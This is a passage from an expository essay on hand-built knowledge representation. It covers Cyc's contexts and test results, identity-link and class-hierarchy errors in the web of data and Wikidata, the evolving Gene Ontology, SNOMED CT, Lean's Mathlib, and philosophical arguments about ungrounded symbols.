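ist(c₁, p) → ist(c₂, A → p)

Here A stands for all the assumptions of c₁ that c₂ does not share. While the house is dark, the condition about light is false, so the program can't conclude that anybody sees a nose. PowerCut can therefore contain "you cannot see anything" without a contradiction. If somebody lights a candle, the author can withdraw that statement, and the program can again draw the conclusion about noses.

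Heart surgery is a harder case. In the everyday context, people can't see each other's hearts because chests are closed, but Lenat's list doesn't include that assumption. "More or less healthy" might cover it, though a program would need further knowledge to make the connection. If nobody has recorded the assumption, it is missing from A. The program then carries the assertion into the surgical context without that condition and concludes that the surgeon can't see the heart.

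This is the qualification problem applied to whole contexts instead of single rules. Microtheories make it more manageable, since one list of assumptions can serve thousands of assertions, and correcting the list can repair them all. But the list can't be complete. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a context for a car accident, whose unstated details include the position of every blade of grass. They consider most such details not worth stating, which is sensible, but an omitted detail can turn out to matter. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, among others, doubted that explicit statements could capture this background at all.

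Combining knowledge from several contexts is also difficult. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, a program has to determine where, if anywhere, Q is true. Suppose Ann lived in Leeds in 2010, and everyone who lived in Leeds in 2023 had to pay a local charge. It doesn't follow that Ann had to pay the charge in either year. To conclude that she had to pay it in 2023, the program would need evidence that she still lived there then.

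Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones by 2023. People adding an assertion no longer had to make it agree with everything else in Cyc, but they had to decide which context to put it in. In 2010 Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, who had studied a version of Cyc released to researchers, reported that this choice could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes.

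### Arguments instead of certainties

Each assertion in Cyc originally had a numeric certainty, like the rules in MYCIN. Lenat points out that people know you can very likely see someone's nose but not their heart, but they don't know whether the probability is 0.999 or 0.99982. The extra digits still had an effect, because a program can compare any two numbers. If one author gave 0.9995 to an assertion about noses and another gave 0.9997 to a conflicting one about scarves, the scarf assertion would win because of digits that both authors had invented. Builders of expert systems sometimes adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. With dozens of authors and hundreds of thousands of rules, this became unmanageable.

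The team replaced nearly all the numbers with defaults. Cyc treats an assertion as true unless it finds a better argument against it. Authors can also add statements such as "A is less likely than B". To answer a question, Cyc gathers arguments on both sides and applies further rules to choose between them.

Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. In the example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc finds an argument for each language and ranks the one for Basque higher because it concerns a narrower group. XCON also gave priority to special cases, but that priority was built into its rule language, whereas in Cyc it is a written rule that people can inspect and change.

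### Giving up complete inference

Cyc's first language described things by filling in slots, as on a form. This made it awkward to express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, which relates three things, or what one government believes another wants. The team moved to a much more expressive language based on predicate calculus. Because greater expressiveness makes reasoning slower, they gave up completeness, the guarantee that a program can eventually derive everything that follows from its knowledge.

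Cyc relies on many specialised reasoners, about 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of location. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program might have to work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The specialised reasoner works out such chains in advance, so it only has to look up the answer.

Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports in the 2023 paper that the team switched it off about ten years earlier because more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The only effect they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

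This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it limits how far users can trust the defaults. Cyc may miss an argument that follows from its assertions, and that argument could be the exception to a default. If it finds the default about noses but runs out of time before it finds the fact about darkness, it will give the wrong answer with an explanation that looks valid.

A new application can require new reasoners as well as new facts. When Cyc gave correct answers too slowly, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often then wrote another reasoner by hand, such as one for balancing chemical equations.

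### The DARPA tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the $34 million High-Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran until 1999. In June 1998 the programme tested two teams' systems on an imaginary crisis in the Persian Gulf. One question was what risks Iran would face if it closed the Strait of Hormuz. One team, led by the company Teknowledge, used Cyc. The other, led by the company SAIC, took only Cyc's most general categories and combined them with several other knowledge bases.

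The organisers gave both teams question templates in advance and filled in the blanks to produce the test. The templates allowed billions of questions, so neither team could prepare an answer to each one. The test had seven batches of about 110 questions each. Experts graded more than 1,500 answers from 0 to 3 on correctness, and separately on their explanations, sources and the formal version of the question.

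| Batch | Share of attempted answers with full marks for correctness |
|---|---|
| Practice questions, available for months | Teknowledge nearly 80%, SAIC nearly 70% |
| First test | Both about 60% |
| Same questions, four days later | Both about 70% |
| New questions of a similar kind | Both about 60% |
| Three batches after a change to the scenario | Teknowledge ahead by about 10 points |

Teknowledge also attempted more questions in every batch. Its lead in accuracy after the scenario changed fits Lenat's hypothesis, because broad knowledge ought to help most when the situation is new. But the organisers likened the comparison to one between students with very different preparation. Cyc was already 14 years old, and a ten-point lead looks modest for that much work.

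The teams spent the days between tests improving their systems, so the experiment measured how quickly people could extend a knowledge base. That is only half of what McCarthy meant by brittleness, and the experiment provided little evidence about the other half, whether the programs could detect their own limits.

Another task was to find ways for military vehicles to get past obstacles such as a destroyed bridge. Cyc's general categories clearly saved work here. One rule covered clearing rubble, breaching a minefield, narrowing a gap and cutting into a river bank, because Cyc already classed all of these as changes to the state of a thing. But the two strongest systems ran on other software. One attempted every problem, and the other attempted fewer but made fewer mistakes. At least one of them also used general categories derived from Cyc, so the results don't compare systems that used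 Cyc's knowledge with systems that didn't.

Other researchers in the programme had mixed experiences of reusing Cyc's categories. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others. Aitken, who extended the general categories to cover sources of information, thought those categories needed reorganising. He also argued that such an ontology is reusable only if its designers record the reasons for their design. Without those reasons, a newcomer can't tell whether it is safe to move a category.

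### Project Halo

Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran a stricter comparison called Project Halo and published the results in 2004. Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams came from Lenat's company, Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and the American research institute SRI, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas.

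Vulcan then locked the systems away and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for university credit. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that nobody had added or removed information. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations.

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most graders gave each of them more than 40% for correctness, which is roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale and close to the average student's result. SRI came first overall, followed closely by Ontoprise and then Cycorp.

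| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions correct | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Time to complete the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 hours |

Cycorp lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with its system's knowledge. When the system couldn't prove one of the multiple-choice answers, it tried to rule out the others, and it sometimes gave two answers and got no credit. On the longer quantitative questions it did slightly better than its rivals. Its explanations were usually accurate, but some ran to more than 16 pages and included so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to find.

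The final section of the exam is more relevant to Lenat's hypothesis, because some of its questions went beyond the textbook and needed a little common sense. SRI clearly won that section. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others', yet its team could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge.

This result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Cycorp used only part of Cyc, and Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly because the subject was fairly self-contained. Four chemists helped SRI formulate the knowledge, and the other teams later said they would do the same if they could try again. The result does suggest that a few months with the right experts can help more than a large store of general knowledge, at least for a well-defined subject.

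All three systems failed badly on one question that tested brittleness almost directly. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the value was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

hydrogen ions = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a pH of about 7.4

A pH above 7 would mean that adding an acid had made pure water alkaline, which is impossible. The shortcut fails because it ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself, which are negligible in a stronger solution but not in this one. A good student would notice that the answer was impossible and look for the reason. To do the same, a program would have to treat its own method as something that could be wrong, and more facts about the world don't provide that ability.

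Cost was another obstacle. Each team spent about $10,000 per page, or roughly $700,000 to encode 70 pages. Vulcan concluded that the cost per page would have to fall considerably before anyone could encode a large part of science.

### Failure or unfinished work?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is still no evidence that it has general intelligence. He partly blames Cycorp's secrecy and isolation. Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and few researchers outside the company used it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023), the creator of Mathematica, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it.

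Lenat and Marcus presented a much more favourable view of Cyc two years before Liu's essay. They emphasise that Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it, and that it can answer an enormous range of common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop. They also acknowledge that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, its grasp of ordinary language is often inadequate, and it is often too slow. Their evidence consists of examples of what Cyc can do at its best rather than scores on an independent test, so it doesn't establish how often Cyc fails.

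Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each one. To build it, the company selling Cyc had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface.

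In another project with the clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. It might connect a mutation to a protein, the protein to a chemical reaction, and the reaction, some ten steps later, to weak bones. The chain often predicted something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records. This is a good use of explicit knowledge, because the statistics narrowed the search and the researchers could use patient data to reject bad explanations.

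According to Liu, however, Cyc's known commercial applications use standard methods that companies such as IBM and Oracle also sell, and Liu finds no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage. This is hard to check because Cycorp has published few details. It withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, in 2017 and the research version in about 2019. Cycorp has depended entirely on commercial work since 2016 and was financially stable as of 2025.

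It seems fair to call the forecasts a failure. It is less clear that Cyc disproved the claim about brittleness, because no outside test compared the same program with and without the hand-written common sense. Of the two tests that came closest, one found a modest benefit and the other found none.

### The sentences that statistics could not resolve

In 1995 Lenat gave examples of sentences that a program could not understand without common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The pen in "The box is in the pen" must be an enclosure, while the pen in "The pen is in the box" is probably for writing. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a few things about police, boxes and pens could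 answer them easily.

Learned models now handle these sentences routinely. Researchers turned the pattern of the police sentence into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, and by 2019 language models with extra training on such problems answered more than 90% correctly. A later review, co-written by Lenat's 2023 co-author Gary Marcus, declared the test defeated. Lenat's own examples are famous and probably appeared in the models' training data, so success on them proves little, but the test contained many less familiar ones.

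Lenat was right that simple word counts would not be enough, and probably right that the sentences require some knowledge of the world. He was wrong that people would have to write that knowledge down first. Marcus maintains in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that machines must still learn to represent and reason about common sense, whatever becomes of Cyc. The 2023 paper supports this with errors made by chatbots of the time, which are weak evidence about current models. For instance, ChatGPT stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

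In the same paper, Lenat and Marcus propose that language models could do some of the reading Lenat had once expected Cyc to do, by translating English into Cyc's formal language. In an early trial, the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3's formula looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that correcting such a formula might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English unaided.

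## Which relations survive when thousands of people share them?

Lenat and Marcus reported that larger teams made Cyc less coherent, even though everyone worked on the same project. Public knowledge bases can have thousands of authors, most of whom have never met. Some of these knowledge bases have lasted for decades, and others contain millions of contradictions.

### Identity links on the web of data

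The web of data is a collection of knowledge graphs that different organisations publish in a common format, so that programs can combine them. Each publisher chooses its own names, so a museum, a library and an encyclopedia may each use a different web address for Albert Einstein. Somebody then has to state that all three addresses refer to the same man. The standard way to do this is with the relation owl:sameAs, from the Web Ontology Language (OWL).

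The relation means strict identity, that is, one thing with two names. Three rules follow from that meaning:

- If a is the same as b, then b is the same as a (symmetry).
- If a is the same as b, and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c (transitivity).
- Whatever is true of a is true of b (substitution).

Unlike identity, which allows no differences, a looser relation such as "is similar to" doesn't have to be transitive, because small differences can add up along a chain.

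Here is a made-up example with five names and four links:

1. museum:Einstein = encyclopedia:Einstein
2. encyclopedia:Einstein = library:Einstein
3. library:Einstein = archive:Einstein
4. archive:Einstein = auction:Einstein

The first three names refer to the physicist, while the archive's and the auction house's names both refer to the same photograph of him. Links 1, 2 and 4 are therefore correct. Whoever wrote link 3 probably just wanted to record that the picture shows Einstein.

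By symmetry and transitivity, all five names now stand for one thing. Six of the ten possible pairs of names equate Einstein with the photograph. If the encyclopedia records that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and the auction house records that the photograph sold for $50,000, a program can deduce that the photograph won a Nobel Prize and that Einstein sold for $50,000.

A wrong link between a group of m names and a group of n names creates m × n false pairs, here 3 × 2 = 6. With 1,000 names in each group, one wrong link would create a million. The same mistake therefore does more damage in a larger collection, and the person who makes it may never see most of the names it merges.

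In *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same* (2010), Harry Halpin, Patrick Hayes and colleagues found that people used owl:sameAs for several relationships looser than identity. Some links joined a thing to something that represents it. Others joined two very similar things, or one thing described in two contexts whose facts should not be combined. Judges who examined a random sample of links found many that did not express identity, but they often disagreed about which ones.

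For *sameAs.cc*, Wouter Beek, Joe Raad and colleagues (2018) took more than 558 million owl:sameAs statements from a 2015 copy of the web of data and computed which names would stand for the same thing if all the statements were true. They found about 49 million groups of names, most of them small. The largest contained 177,794 names, including those of Albert Einstein, the countries of the world and the empty string, so a program that applied the rules of identity to it would conclude that Einstein is a country.

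A few bad links are enough to merge large groups, so most links may still be right. Publishers can also use a weaker relation, such as "close match" in SKOS, a web standard for thesauri. The designers of SKOS deliberately did not make this relation transitive, so that errors would not build up along a chain. But without transitivity, a program can no longer carry facts from one name to the next, which was the main reason for linking them.

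### Wikidata's class hierarchy

Wikidata avoids some of this trouble because its volunteers edit one shared graph, in which Einstein needs only one entry. In *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems*, Patel-Schneider and Doğan report that it had more than 118 million items by September 2025. They consider most of its statements correct, but its class hierarchy is in worse condition.

Two relations hold the hierarchy together. "Instance of" links a particular thing to its class, and "subclass of" links a class to a broader class. The intended rule is:

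x instance of A ∧ A subclass of B → x instance of B

If Raja is an instance of tiger, and tiger is a subclass of mammal, then Raja is an instance of mammal. Tiger is also an instance of species, but that doesn't make Raja a species, because this inference doesn't apply to two "instance of" links in a row. If another editor writes that tiger is a *subclass* of species, however, it follows that Raja is a species. This mistake is easy to make in English because people use "is a" for both relations.

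Wikidata's software does not apply the rule itself, so an editor who makes this change sees none of its consequences. Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, found 120 items that were instances of themselves. Only seven were correct, all very general classes such as "entity". "Bennifer", a nickname for Jennifer Lopez and Ben Affleck as a couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. Some larger errors arose because communities of editors modelled their subjects differently. For example, the classes for combat vehicles did not fit those for vehicles in general.

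Disjointness statements, which say that nothing can belong to both of two classes, help to expose such errors. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, wrote queries to find every class and item that broke one of these statements. *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure* (2025) counts classes that have no path to "entity", the top of the hierarchy. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, give a figure for facts that break a type constraint, such as a rule about what kinds of thing can have a "notable work".

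| Problem | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An item belongs to two disjoint classes | 9,951,333 | August 2024 |
| A class is a subclass of two disjoint classes | 86,042 | August 2024 |
| A class has no path to "entity" | 28,648 of about 4.2 million | 2025 |
| A fact breaks a type constraint | about 6 million | May 2026 |

Doğan and Patel-Schneider traced the disjointness violations to 14,480 classes at the top of the affected branches, so these counts overstate the number of separate mistakes. Almost three quarters of those classes (10,656) were kinds of gene. They caused violations because editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for a physical molecule, and Wikidata declares abstract entities and concrete objects disjoint.

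A correct fact can be flagged because the constraint is wrong. Wikidata had a rule that every vehicle belongs to exactly one of four classes, for land, water, air and space, but a seaplane belongs to both the water and air classes. Peng and colleagues note that many of the 6 million flagged facts are valid. One of them records *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, a dog who acted in the film. The constraint allowed humans and animal actors, but Wikidata classed Max as an "individual animal", a broader category that the constraint did not include.

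Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, randomly sampled Wikidata items from six subjects and found structural inconsistencies in at least 40% of them, and in nearly all of the items in some subjects. Their strict rules counted even redundant links as errors, so these figures probably overstate the practical harm.

Repairs have had mixed results. Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed the 113 incorrect loops and some related mistakes, which roughly halved the number of classes with an implausibly long chain of instances beneath them. They also removed a link that had put more than 3,000 chemical classes at two levels of the hierarchy. The number of such conflicts still rose from 3,159 to 3,446, because many of the same classes had a second conflicting link through biochemistry.

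Peng and colleagues tried a more drastic repair. They asked three language models whether each class was really a subclass of the one above it, and whether the reverse was true, then merged or removed classes accordingly. This reduced 4.2 million classes to 35,000 while keeping nearly all the items and about 93% of the facts. On most tests, the smaller graph did about as well as the original or better. The original hierarchy seems to have been far larger than those tests required, since 93% of its classes had no instances.

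### The Gene Ontology

Biologists began the Gene Ontology in 1998 to describe genes in mice, flies and yeast with the same words. It has three hierarchies of terms, for what a gene's product does, which biological process it contributes to and where in the cell it acts. *Representing virus-host interactions and other multi-organism processes in the Gene Ontology* describes how trained curators read research papers and attach terms to genes. Each of these annotations cites its source and has a code for the type of evidence. Software adds other annotations, which the code also identifies, so cautious users can exclude them.

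This system has lasted and grown, but its growth affects anyone who relies on it. A typical experiment yields a list of genes that are unusually active or inactive in some disease. To interpret the list, researchers check whether any term applies to more of those genes than expected by chance. The result depends on which terms exist and which genes they are applied to.

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*. They analysed the same 104 gene lists, taken from studies of 92 diseases with data from more than 23,000 human samples, using every yearly version of the ontology and its annotations from 2004 to 2015.

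For influenza, the 2004 version gave four significant terms, none related to the immune system, and the 2015 version gave 112. For pancreatic cancer, the 2004 version gave no significant terms and the 2015 version gave 81.

The term "response to interferon-gamma" shows why. Researchers had known since 1981 that the body produces interferon-gamma to fight influenza, but the ontology didn't include the term until March 2008. By 2011 only 15 genes were annotated with it. Two of these were among the 967 genes on the influenza list, too few for the term to be significant. By 2012 the term applied to 87 genes, and it became significant. Tomczak and colleagues think the increase probably came from research that followed the 2009 flu pandemic.

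They scored the overlap between two sets of results with the Jaccard index:

terms in both sets ÷ terms in either set

A score of 1 means the sets are identical. Even if all four of the early influenza terms had been among the later 112, the score would have been only 4/112, or about 0.04. When Tomczak and colleagues combined the 2015 annotations with the 2004 ontology, the median score was 0.27. When they kept the 2015 ontology and changed only the annotations, the median was 0.1 or lower for every annotation version up to 2010.

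The index treats two terms as completely different even when they mean almost the same thing. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes an earlier study by Groß and colleagues, who counted similar terms as matches and found the results surprisingly stable. Tomczak and colleagues reply that Groß's team compared versions at most about four years apart, and that small yearly changes add up over a decade. Similarity between terms also can't explain an increase from four terms to 112.

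Much of the change came from filling gaps, so many of the early results were incomplete rather than wrong. But by 2015 curators had also deleted 6,833 links between terms, equal to almost a third of all the links in the 2004 version. Tomczak and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their gene lists with the exact versions they used. Others can then repeat the analysis, because the project keeps its old versions.

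### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for medical records, with more than 350,000 concepts for diseases, body parts, procedures and other matters. Its authors write definitions in a very limited logic. In simplified form, two of them are:

appendicitis = disease ∧ some inflammation ∧ located in some part of the appendix

intestinal inflammation = disease ∧ some inflammation ∧ located in some part of the intestine

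Another statement places the appendix within the intestine. A program called a classifier can then deduce that appendicitis is a kind of intestinal inflammation. Nobody has to remember to add that link, or the equivalent links for hundreds of similar diseases, by hand.

SNOMED CT's authors can't use "not" or a true "or", as in AT&T's C-Classic. This restriction keeps the classifier fast. Franz Baader, Sebastian Brandt and Carsten Lutz proved in 2005 that for this family of languages, the time to work out the whole hierarchy grows only polynomially with its size. SNOMED CT's authors can therefore reclassify all of it whenever they make a change and look for unexpected results before publication. With a more expressive logic, they might have had to give up complete inference, as Cyc's team did.

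The drawback is that authors can't fully define a concept such as "injury without infection", so they have to define it partially and place some of its links by hand. The classifier also spreads any mistake in the statements it starts from. Alan Rector, Sebastian Brandt and Thomas Schneider named their 2011 study of SNOMED CT's hierarchies *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* after an error of this kind, in which correct logic produced wrong anatomy.

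SNOMED International, funded by its member countries, published new editions twice a year until it switched to monthly releases in 2022. It never deletes a concept or reuses its code. When a concept turns out to be ambiguous or a duplicate, the organization marks it inactive, records the reason and usually points to a replacement. Old patient records therefore remain readable. The Boston hospital's thyroid alert failed because nobody had added a drug's new code to its rule. A pointer from the old code to the new one could have prevented that if the hospital's software had followed it.

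### Lean's mathematics library

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step of each proof. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean, and anyone can use its theorems to prove new ones.

*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that the library had 15,000 lines of code when its founders separated it from Lean in 2017, and 140,000 two years later. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that by October 2026 it had 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. By comparison, XCON had become hard to change with 6,200 rules.

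The difference arises mainly because ordinary mathematics is monotonic. A new theorem can't make an old one false, so contributors don't have to check the 45 billion or so possible pairs of theorems for conflicts. Changing a definition can invalidate a proof, but contributors find out because the proof no longer compiles.

Such changes are very common, because contributors keep generalising and reorganising the library. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe how this refactoring works. In outline:

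1. A contributor changes a definition or a theorem and proposes the new version.
2. Lean recompiles everything that depends on it and reports each proof that fails.
3. The contributor repairs those proofs. Programs called linters also check the code for common weaknesses, such as proof steps that are likely to break later.
4. A reviewer judges whether the design is a good one, and one of about 30 maintainers gives final approval.
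5. If a theorem has a new name, the old name keeps working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

One refactoring of Mathlib resembles Reiter's solution to the frame problem. Mathlib used to have a separate class for each combination of an algebraic structure, such as a group, and a kind of order, so *a* kinds of structure and *b* kinds of order could need *a* × *b* classes. Contributors replaced the combined classes with separate ones for structure and order, plus a condition that the two are compatible. The number of classes now grows roughly as *a* + *b*, and the whole library compiled 6% faster after the change.

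Parts of Mathlib can still interfere with one another. Many proofs use a command that simplifies a formula with whatever suitable theorems the library contains, so adding a theorem can change the simplified formula and break the next step of an old proof. A new rule in XCON could similarly change which rule ran first, but someone had to notice the resulting bad configuration. Lean identifies the broken proof before the change enters the library.

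Mathlib has also survived the change from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was in practice a different language. Between 2021 and 2023, the community moved the whole library to Lean 4. A program translated what it could, and people repaired the rest, at a rate of about a million lines in ten months. They left more than 5,000 notes where a faithful translation had not been possible, and about 1,500 of these remained in 2025.

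The kernel can't tell whether a definition expresses what its author meant. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone defines the distance between two natural numbers as:

distance(a, b) = a − b

The distance from 5 to 3 is then 2, but the distance from 3 to 5 is 0. Lean accepts the definition. It also accepts proofs that every number is at distance 0 from itself and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because both theorems are true of this "distance". The mistake shows up only if someone tries to prove that the distance is the same in both directions.

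Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from real mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but this version leaves out the word "positive":

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement compiles, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will compile, so this mistake is fairly harmless. It would be worse if the faulty statement were true but much easier to prove than the real theorem. Lean would then certify the proof, and a careless reader would believe that somebody had proved the real theorem.

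Human reviewers therefore have to read the definitions, which can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. According to Xena, whose author had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully, the strongest evidence that they were right was that the proof worked. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition will often block some step of a long proof, as a wrong definition of distance would. The kernel can have faults too, and Lean's developers had to fix one in 2026 that affected its soundness.

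### Definitions, checks and upkeep

The vocabularies that have lasted consist mostly of definitions and classifications, with little advice on what to do. Appendicitis is an inflammation of the appendix in both Copenhagen and Leeds, although the probability that a given patient has it differs. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a prime number doesn't change from one decade to the next. Mathlib is therefore very good evidence that a hand-built representation can grow, but much weaker evidence that one can move to a new setting. The Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT are more relevant to whether one can move, and both have needed constant revision.

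The timing of automatic checks matters too. Lean's checks run before a change enters Mathlib, and SNOMED CT's run before each release. Wikidata reports many broken constraints, but mostly after the edit, and volunteers decide whether to act on the reports. According to WikidataCon's *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (2025), the community has paid less attention to fixing problems than to adding classes. Anyone can publish an owl:sameAs link without any check.

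Somebody also has to be responsible for repairs. The Gene Ontology has trained curators, and SNOMED International collects fees from its members. Mathlib depends partly on paid staff at the Lean FRO, a non-profit, but many contributors are volunteers or work on it alongside other jobs. Regular pay may matter less than a lasting commitment. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* states that the maintainers agree to indefinitely look after any code they accept, so they have a reason to reject code that would be hard to maintain.

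AI systems can now write checked proofs much faster than people can review them, so it is possible to see what checking achieves without upkeep. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the proof impressive but expect the code to have little continuing value, because people can hardly use or build on it. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already writing in Lean. The team tried to tidy up the AI's code for long-term use, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded the code. They then wrote their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

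## How do symbols behave when nothing ties them to the world?

Lean accepts a faulty definition of "distance" because its kernel checks only the formula. The name is for human readers, who know what a distance is and can see that the formula doesn't fit. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that names like this were misleading the AI researchers who chose them.

### The renaming test

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine explains as names for what a programmer would like some code to do, rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's advice that a programmer who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

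The test also works on stored facts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, discusses McDermott's example of a program that represents happiness as a state of mind:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

If you replace all three names with arbitrary ones, you get G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

A single fact is an easy target, so here is a slightly larger, made-up knowledge base about a stack of coloured blocks:

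1. above(red, green)
2. above(green, blue)
3. above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)

A program can deduce from these that the red block is above the blue one. After renaming, the knowledge base looks like this:

1. G1(G2, G3)
2. G1(G3, G4)
3. G1(x, y) ∧ G1(y, z) → G1(x, z)

The program can still deduce G1(G2, G4), so renaming makes no difference to its reasoning. But a human reader can no longer tell what the subject is, because the statements are equally true of an office or a map:

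| Symbol | Blocks | Office | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | is above | has authority over | is north of |
| G2 | the red block | Ann | Oslo |
| G3 | the green block | Bob | Berlin |
| G4 | the blue block | Carol | Rome |

### How far more facts narrow the choice

Suppose somebody stands a tall yellow block next to the green and blue ones and rests the red block across the top. Red is now above yellow, but yellow is neither above nor below green or blue. With G5 for the yellow block, the knowledge base gains these facts:

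G1(G2, G5)

¬G1(G3, G5) ∧ ¬G1(G5, G3)

¬G1(G4, G5) ∧ ¬G1(G5, G4)

The new facts rule out the map. If neither of two places is north of the other, they are at the same latitude, so G5 would have to share a latitude with both Berlin and Rome, which are at different latitudes. The office still fits if Dan works under Ann and the only authority among Dan, Bob and Carol is Bob's over Carol. A family tree also fits, with Ann as the mother of Bob and Dan, and Bob as the father of Carol.

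A fact that introduces a new symbol may not narrow the choice at all. For example, you can't lift a block that has another on top of it:

G1(x, y) → ¬G6(y)

In the stack, G6 means "you can lift it". In the office, it can mean "has no boss".

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general point in a 1928 review of Bertrand Russell's theory that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the theorem that any collection with the right number of members has some system of relations with any structure you choose. For example, the original three statements are all true if G2, G3 and G4 are a spoon, the Moon and the number 7, and G1 is the list of pairs (spoon, Moon), (Moon, 7) and (spoon, 7). If we add that nothing bears G1 to itself, the statements imply that at least three things exist, but as a description of pure structure they establish nothing more.

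Hilary Putnam's permutation argument starts instead from words with their ordinary meanings. Suppose "red" now names the green block, "green" the blue block and "blue" the red block. Suppose "above" also changes to match, so that it holds between two blocks whenever the real relation holds between the blocks that used to have their names. The sentence above(green, blue) is now about the blue block and the red block, and it is still true, although the blue block is at the bottom of the stack. If you shuffle everything in the universe and adjust every relation this way, every true sentence stays true, so no further sentence in the same language could rule out the shuffled meanings.

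Facts can still narrow the choice a great deal. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Newman's argument. On the first, a structural theory specifies only how many things there are. On the second, it specifies the whole pattern of relations between things, which is far from trivial, but not what those things are. The yellow block shows the difference, since it changed the pattern and so ruled out the map.

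The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some relations are more natural than others, and that a good interpretation should prefer the natural ones. "Is above" is a much better candidate than a list of pairs involving a spoon and the Moon. With a large enough knowledge base, perhaps only one sensible interpretation would remain. But a person would recognise it as sensible by using knowledge of blocks and offices that the program doesn't have.

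### Harnad's dictionary

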